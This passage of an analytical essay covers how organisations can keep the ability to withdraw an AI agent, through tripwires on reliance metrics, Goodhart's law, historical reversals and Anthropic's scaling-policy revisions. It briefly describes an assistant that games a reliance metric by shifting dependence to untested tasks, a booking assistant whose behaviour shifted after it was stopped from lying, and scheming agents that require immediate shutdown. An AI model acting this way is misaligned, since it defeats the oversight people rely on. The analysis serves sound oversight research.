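Without that preparation, she could still train people in month 18 while the agent kept working. This would take about six months, and if the fault affected 3% of claims, the office would make about 1,800 wrong decisions in the meantime. She could avoid most of those errors if the supplier could restore the previous version. So losing the ability to shut the agent down immediately doesn't mean losing control permanently. The dilemma is worst when the agent has to stop at once, for instance because a court orders it or the agent turns out to be scheming.

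### Leading and lagging measures

A leading measure changes while acting is still practical for the people in charge, and a lagging one changes afterwards. The same measure can lead one event and lag another. A withdrawal test lags behind the loss of practice, because people fail it only after their skill has faded, but in this example it leads both the visible harm and the month 16 limit.

| Measure | Leading or lagging | Reason |
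|---|---|---|
| Incentive audit | Leading | The supplier can do it before any office uses the agent, though it misses people who simply adapt |
| Functions that depend on one system | Leading | Managers connect services to a system before staff forget how to work without it |
| Claims that a caseworker decides before opening the draft | Leading | Practice stops before skill fades |
| Planted-error test | Probably leading | People may stop checking while they still know how to |
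| Recruits' unaided decisions | Leading | Recruits who never learn show up before experienced staff retire |
| Withdrawal test of all staff | Depends on the date | It detects a loss that has already happened, but perhaps not yet an unaffordable one |
| Program modules that someone can explain | Depends on who leaves | The share can collapse in a day if one programmer resigns |
| Appeals, complaints and incident reports | Lagging | Somebody has to suffer harm, notice it and report it |

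Waiting times and the number of claims decided are worse than lagging indicators, because they may keep improving for as long as the agent works. The size of the workforce can also mislead. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* observes that embodied AI replaces tasks within jobs, which makes the disruption harder to see than when earlier automation replaced whole jobs. The benefits office could have 40 caseworkers on its payroll from month 0 to month 24, even as the agent took over some of their tasks.

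The earliest measures are also the easiest to explain away. If caseworkers stop writing down their own decisions before consulting the tool, this might only mean that they trust a good tool. Parson describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when scientists are unsure how many fish people can safely catch, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate and people catch too many. A director under pressure to cut waiting times could likewise favour the optimistic reading of an ambiguous result, but would find the result of a withdrawal test harder to dispute.

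### Technologies that people reversed

The historian Thomas P. Hughes's theory of technological momentum resembles Collingridge's view. People can steer a technology fairly freely while it is young. As it grows, firms, habits and other technologies adapt to it, and it increasingly shapes society. Momentum makes a large system hard but not impossible to redirect, and people have reversed some technologies after nearly everyone had adopted them.

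Leaded petrol doesn't fit either of Collingridge's premises well. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how General Motors adopted a lead additive in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, although an equally effective alcohol additive was available. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The harm was therefore foreseeable, and at least one expert also foresaw the dilemma in outline.

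Late control also worked. Lead emissions from petrol were highest in the mid-1970s, when they reached roughly 200,000 tonnes a year in both the United States and Europe. Children's blood lead fell quickly once the phase-out began, and by 2012 nearly every country had finished it. But control was slow, coming 50 to 70 years after Henderson's warning. The damage to exposed children was mostly permanent, and the soil still contains the lead.

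Ignorance explains only part of the delay. Newman writes in *The end of the world's leaded petrol era* that companies kept polluting for many decades after the evidence of harm had become incontrovertible. For decades, almost all the research came from the industry or from scientists it paid. An office that learns about its agent only from the supplier could have the same difficulty.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, fit the premise about knowledge better. Parson includes them among the cases in which scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm after a product was in wide use. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning to 1974, when Molina and Rowland showed how CFCs could destroy ozone. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, after a delay of thirteen years, which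 is long but much shorter than fifty.

These reversals are good evidence against the strict reading, but they show more about switching to a substitute than about shutting a technology down. People replaced an ingredient and kept their cars and refrigerators, and chemists still knew how to make unleaded fuel while everyone was burning leaded fuel. The equivalent for the benefits office would be replacing its agent with a better one. Going back to 40 people who decide claims by hand would be more like giving up cars, and neither case involved a change of that kind.

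### False alarms and lost benefits

Acting early also means sometimes acting unnecessarily. If the director had switched off a good agent in month 12, she would have created a backlog of 12,500 claims for no benefit. Even the plan to keep half the claims with caseworkers could harm claimants. If caseworkers get 5% of decisions wrong and the agent gets 2% wrong, caseworkers deciding 5,000 claims a month would make about 150 more errors than the agent would.

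Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, discuss the frequent claim that precaution leads governments to over-regulate minor or imaginary risks. According to a summary by Irish Environment, they reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and found that only four, including US swine flu and saccharin, were in fact false alarms. In about 30 cases the evidence pointed to a real risk. In the rest, either it was still unclear whether there was a risk, or there were problems with how people had defined the risk.

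All 88 cases had already been called false alarms, so the finding that only four were real false alarms mainly suggests that people use the label too freely. It doesn't measure how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. Some of the unresolved cases might also turn out to be false alarms. And health hazards may be a poor guide to AI tools, whose benefits to users are often immediate and large.

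A false alarm does much less harm if the measure it prompts is reversible. If each caseworker decides ten claims a week before seeing the agent's draft, the office spends extra time on about 1,700 claims a month, roughly a sixth of the total. The decisions lose little accuracy, because caseworkers can still compare them with the draft. If later tests show that everyone has kept their skills, the director can cut the ten claims to five the following week. Under uncertainty, Parson recommends controls like this one, which regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

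This answers only part of the objection. A false alarm still wastes staff time, and people who have sat through several unnecessary exercises may not take the next one seriously. A mild measure also isn't enough if the agent is scheming. Parson would also give technical bodies more authority to adjust controls quickly, and he acknowledges that this raises questions about accountability and democratic legitimacy.

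The political incentives mostly favour waiting. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, clearly assigned and often short-term, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer, more widely spread and usually come later. The director would have to justify the practice hours in this year's budget, while her successor might be the one to deal with a shutdown that went badly.

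### How long the interval may be

Leaded petrol took decades to spread around the world. PreventionWeb, reporting on a later volume of the European Environment Agency's study, says that people now adopt technologies faster and that risks may develop faster than society can recognise and respond to them.

AI can spread through organisations within months. Anthropic reports that weekly users of its government product have grown eightfold since February 2026, which means they doubled about every two and a half months. By contrast, in UK financial services, the share of AI uses implemented by outside suppliers took two years to roughly double. An office that adopted an agent last month can probably still go back to working without it, but how long that remains possible depends on how fast its staff lose practice or leave.

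When adoption grows rapidly, most offices are recent adopters that could learn from the few early ones. Suppose the number of benefits offices using an agent grew eightfold every eight months. When the earliest adopters reached month 16, 64 times as many offices would be using the agent as when they started. Half of those offices would have had it for less than three months, so they would still have nearly all their capable caseworkers. They could learn from the earliest offices if somebody had tested those offices and published the results. If each one instead waited until it saw harm itself, most of them would pass their limits within a few months of one another.

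## Tripwires on reliance metrics and how they can be gamed

An office that doesn't want to wait for visible harm can set a tripwire, a threshold on a test result that triggers an action agreed in advance. The director sets it in month 0, while the agent is new and the rule puts little burden on anyone. She then doesn't have to win the argument from scratch in month 12, when waiting times are short and people can easily explain away a worrying result.

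### A tripwire for the benefits office

A tripwire has four parts, which the benefits office could fill in like this:

| Part | The office's rule |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of each month's claims that caseworkers could decide without the agent, from a withdrawal test every three months |
| Threshold | Below half (5,000 of 10,000 claims) |
| Action | The office resumes hiring and trains five caseworkers a month until the share is back above three-quarters |
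| Party bound to act | The director, using money the ministry set aside in month 0 |

Unless the rule specifies what action follows, the test result is only recorded in the annual report. The rule also has to name who must act, or the director and the ministry can each wait for the other.

Writing the rule out also shows that its threshold is too low. In month 12 exactly 20 caseworkers, or half, can work unaided. The rule requires fewer than half, so hiring doesn't start until the next test in month 15. One month later, a shutdown becomes more disruptive than the office can bear. If recruiting takes two months, the first recruit starts after the office has passed that limit. A threshold of 65% would have started the hiring in month 9.

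The rule also has to cover unclear results. If the director tests ten of the 40 caseworkers and six pass, her best estimate is 60%, but the true share could plausibly be from about a third to four-fifths. She could decide beforehand to test all 40 if less than 70% of the sample passes.

### Thresholds that exist today

Some AI developers already publish rules of this form, though mostly about what their models can do. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

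One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and are capable enough of autonomous action and subterfuge to plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. The policy doesn't quantify "highly relied on". It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't commit such sabotage. The benefits office's agent has no inclination to sabotage, so its supplier could honestly make that argument even in month 24, when only five capable caseworkers are left.

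The same policy shows how hard it is to write a precise threshold. One of its thresholds, for automated research, applies if AI doubles the rate of AI progress, among other conditions. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. A benefits office would face a similar question if it hired new caseworkers as fast as the old ones lost their skills.

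According to Anthropic, rules including the EU AI Act's codes of practice and laws in California and New York have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A developer can publish such a framework without including any figure for what its customers' staff can still do unaided, as Anthropic has done. The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, but these reports can act as a tripwire only after the harm has happened.

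Financial regulation has something closer to a tripwire on dependence. In November 2025, European authorities designated critical technology providers under rules that can trigger oversight by a named authority when reliance on a provider is heavy. But these rules cover only dependence on suppliers, so a bank could satisfy its overseers even if its staff had forgotten how to assess a loan.

Moon and Boudreaux wrote in April 2026 that no widely accepted metrics track how AI erodes human decision-making, and that existing AI evaluations don't assess this erosion. They want standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to add such metrics to their existing measures of reliability and security. In July, the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), still listed clear and usable red lines for loss of control as a research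 priority.

### Goodhart's law

A metric may stop measuring what it used to measure once it has consequences. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, three of which can occur even when everyone is honest.

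In the *regressional* form, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose caseworkers' real accuracy without the agent averages 80%, and chance accounts for half the variation in their test scores. A caseworker who scores 90% probably has a real accuracy of about 85%. If the director picks the ten highest scorers as her emergency reserve, they will do worse in an emergency than they did on the test. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to deal with, because she can correct for it statistically. Manheim and Garrabrant add that no imperfect measure avoids it completely.

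The *extremal* form appears when selection pushes a measure outside the range in which people studied it. Among ordinary caseworkers, those who approve 20% of planted errors probably check drafts more carefully than those who approve 60%. But a director who promotes only people who approve none may select people who reject nearly every draft, right or wrong. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this form is especially worrying because behaviour changes sharply, often with little or no warning.

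A *causal* failure happens when somebody changes a sign of the goal without affecting the goal itself. The director might notice that caseworkers who keep the old manual on their desks do better without the agent. They keep it there because they practise. If she gives everyone a manual, the share of desks with one rises to 100%, but nobody's skill improves.

Only the *adversarial* form needs another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. If a ministry paid offices a bonus for each caseworker who passed a withdrawal test, managers might drill their staff on the 20 claims in the test.

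El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that whether chasing a measure is merely useless or does harm depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. Suppose 980 of 1,000 benefits offices honestly report between 10 and 35 capable caseworkers, with small errors, while the other 20 falsely report 40. A regulator who exempts the 20 highest scorers from further tests exempts exactly the offices that lied. Preventing a few large false reports can therefore matter more than making every test slightly more accurate.

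### Who does the gaming

The office itself has the simplest ways to game the tripwire. It can keep 20 names on its list of capable caseworkers after eight of them have stopped practising. It can also change what counts as demand. In month 16, 15 caseworkers can decide 3,750 claims, or 37.5% of the total. If the office reclassifies 3,000 claims as "automatic renewals" and leaves them out of the total, the share rises to 54% and the tripwire doesn't trip. The rule should therefore fix the definition of a claim as well as the threshold.

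A developer can do something similar with a published benchmark. Encourage Learning, for example, deducts points when a model gives a student the final answer or asks no guiding questions. A developer could train a model to hold back the answer and ask a question whenever a student says "don't tell me". The score would go up, but the spreadsheet user, who never says that, would still get finished formulas. The developer might sincerely believe the product had improved.

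Training a model directly against a reliance metric can shift reliance to tasks the metric doesn't cover. Suppose the spreadsheet assistant loses reward when users can't write formulas unaided, but the test doesn't cover charts. The assistant starts teaching formulas, which earns lower ratings, and recovers the lost ratings by producing charts so complete that nobody learns to make one. Users' unaided success rises from 30% to 60% on formulas and falls from 60% to 20% on charts. Only the formula figure is published, so reliance appears to have fallen even though average unaided success across both tasks has dropped from 45% to 40%.

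The assistant doesn't have to plan this, because training favours whatever behaviour is still rewarded. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the booking assistant shifted in a similar way after a veto stopped it from lying.

The remedy depends on who is responsible. A fine might deter an office from inventing caseworkers, and new questions would expose a developer who had trained for the old ones. With the charts, there is nobody to deter, so someone has to look for reliance in tasks the metric leaves out.

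### Rules that become too expensive to keep

A tripwire can also fail when the number is accurate and everyone accepts it. Suppose the director's rule had been to switch the agent off once unaided capacity fell to half. Obeying it in month 12 would create a backlog of 12,500 claims. If she made one exception and waited until month 24, the backlog would be 35,000, so she would have a much stronger reason to make a second exception than she had for the first. The Pentagon built this kind of exception into its order by letting units apply to keep Claude past the deadline.

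The supplier can foresee this too. If it doubts that the director will ever act on her threat, it has little reason to help her avoid having to carry it out.

Anthropic is the best-documented case of an organisation changing its own tripwire. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risk acceptable. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original version said this commitment implied a temporary pause in training if safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) removed the general commitment.

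Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, which it calls a "zone of ambiguity". For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to implement alone.

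Version 3.4 adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model above its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. Anthropic itself judges whether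 either condition holds, and says it will often lack the information to be sure.

People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitments broken.

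Both sides can be right about the facts, because the written rule allowed changes and many people relied on a spoken version that didn't. Anthropic can remove the tripwire that binds it, since its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and its board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company.

The case is only indirect evidence about reliance. Competitors made Anthropic's pledge hard to keep, whereas lost skills would hold back the benefits office. Anthropic also changed the rule before it reached the higher levels, so nobody saw it ignore a tripwire that had clearly tripped. A less demanding part of the policy worked. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for some models without being certain that the models had crossed the threshold, and it describes the cost as reasonable. Anthropic kept the commitment it could manage and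 dropped the open-ended one, and the director should expect to do roughly the same.

Anthropic still delayed models after dropping the pledge. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models and moving the start of its next model's training from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the six-week training delay as proactive, not a response to a particular safety risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors don't always react badly to caution.

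No published threshold required this delay, however, and outsiders couldn't have demanded it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing in November, but a tripwire is supposed to work even when the people in charge are unwilling.

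### Why a locked-in customer stops checking

If the office can't easily leave its supplier, it also has less reason to look for faults. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, turned this idea into a mathematical model in July. A supplier chooses how open to inspection its system is ($t$) and how much it does to prevent harm ($e$). A customer then buys the system if $t$ meets a minimum standard, and chooses how closely to monitor it ($m$). The probability of harm is 0.6 minus $e$ in their worked example. Two further quantities connect the players:

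$$p = 1 - \exp(-\alpha t - \beta m), \qquad \delta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\delta}{1+s}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that usable evidence of harm comes to light. It rises with openness and monitoring, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly each counts. The term $\delta_{\text{eff}}$ is how much the customer can recover by acting on the evidence. It shrinks as the switching cost $s$ grows, because a supplier can ignore complaints from a customer who can't leave. With $s = 9$, the customer can recover only a tenth of what it could if it were free to leave.

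The customer therefore monitors less, so evidence surfaces less often. The supplier then expects fewer penalties and does less to prevent harm. It meets the minimum standard for openness but never exceeds it, because extra openness costs money and helps the regulator catch the supplier. Burnat and Davidson call this *proxy compliance*, meaning that the supplier satisfies the visible requirement while preventing less harm than would be best for society.

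| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Monitoring | Prevention | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Easier switching cuts the probability of harm by about 27%. Under the same equations, the probability would still be about 21% if switching cost nothing, so lock-in makes the problem worse but is not the only cause. Sufficiently strong independent audits work at any level of lock-in because they produce evidence without relying on the customer.

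The monitoring column shows that the customer hardly monitors at all in the first row, where checking isn't worth the trouble, or in the last, where there is no harm left to find. A tripwire on how much time caseworkers spend checking drafts therefore couldn't distinguish an office that has given up on checking from one with a faultless agent.

Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and didn't fit them to data. Their model has one supplier, one period and a fixed switching cost, whereas the office's dependence grows every month. It also assumes that the supplier can prevent all the harm if it tries. That assumption suits a fault such as miscounted pension income better than lost skill, which can occur even when the agent works perfectly. The model does explain why the director shouldn't rely on the supplier's certificates just because they are in order, especially once she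 can no longer switch suppliers.

### Making a tripwire harder to game or waive

Unannounced withdrawal tests are a good defence against inflated lists of capable staff. Suppose the office lists 20 capable caseworkers, of whom only 12 can do the work. If an inspector gives five of the 20, chosen at random, some old claims to decide, there is only about a 5% chance that all five pass. Using old claims means the test doesn't affect current claimants. If managers respond by keeping everybody in practice all year, the rule has achieved its purpose. But an afternoon's test won't show how long retraining would take.

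An office that runs its own test can choose an easy month or easy claims. An outside body could keep the claims secret and compare the test with records the office can't easily alter, such as how many decisions it issued during the supplier's last outage. Several measures that share a weakness offer less protection than their number suggests. For example, if three figures are based on the same staff list, an error in the list would make all three wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several metrics leads to much the same dynamics as using one.

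Burnat and Davidson warn that outside auditors and the organisations they audit may share an interest in seeming rigorous. Anthropic's policy says its external reviewers should have no financial interest in the company and should not get all their income from it and similar companies. The policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers models above the automated-research threshold and leaves out significant information. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review of any risk report, though that review may be private. A separate, roughly annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. The ministry would be a questionable auditor of the benefits office, because it wants short waiting times as much as the director does.

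Developers can protect a metric by keeping it out of training. A developer who trains on a published reliance benchmark could hold back a second set of questions on other tasks. If the score rises by 20 points on the published set and by two on the hidden one, the model has mostly learned the test. The hidden set loses its value if the developer keeps using it to choose which models to release, since selection can favour a trait that training never rewarded. Suppose a model that should fail has a 10% chance of passing by luck. A developer who tests ten slightly different versions has a 65% chance of at least one pass. Developers should therefore report the number of attempts beside the score.

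None of this helps if the director waives the rule, and the best protection against that is to make obeying it cheap. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it turned one capability threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted more evaluation and preparation instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. The benefits office could replace its single tripwire with a series:

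| Share of claims that staff can decide unaided | Month reached if nobody acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6 | Each caseworker decides ten claims a week before opening the draft |
| 62.5% | 9 | The office resumes hiring, and recruits learn without the agent |
| 50% | 12 | The agent gets no new kinds of work, and an outside body tests all staff every month |
| 37.5% | 16 | Caseworkers take back 2,500 claims a month |

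Each action should make the next one less likely to be needed. The early ones are also easy to undo, so a false alarm does little harm and the director has less reason to dispute the result. If she still wants a waiver, the rule could require an outside body to approve it, publish the reason and end it after 60 days.

Small actions can become proxies too. An office that resumes hiring but lets recruits learn from the agent's drafts follows the rule but gains nothing, so it should count only recruits who can decide claims unaided. The series of actions is also too slow if the agent turns out to be scheming, so the office needs a separate rule to disconnect the agent at once, whatever the backlog. The director is much more likely to obey that rule if the earlier steps have kept 30 caseworkers in practice than if she has only five.
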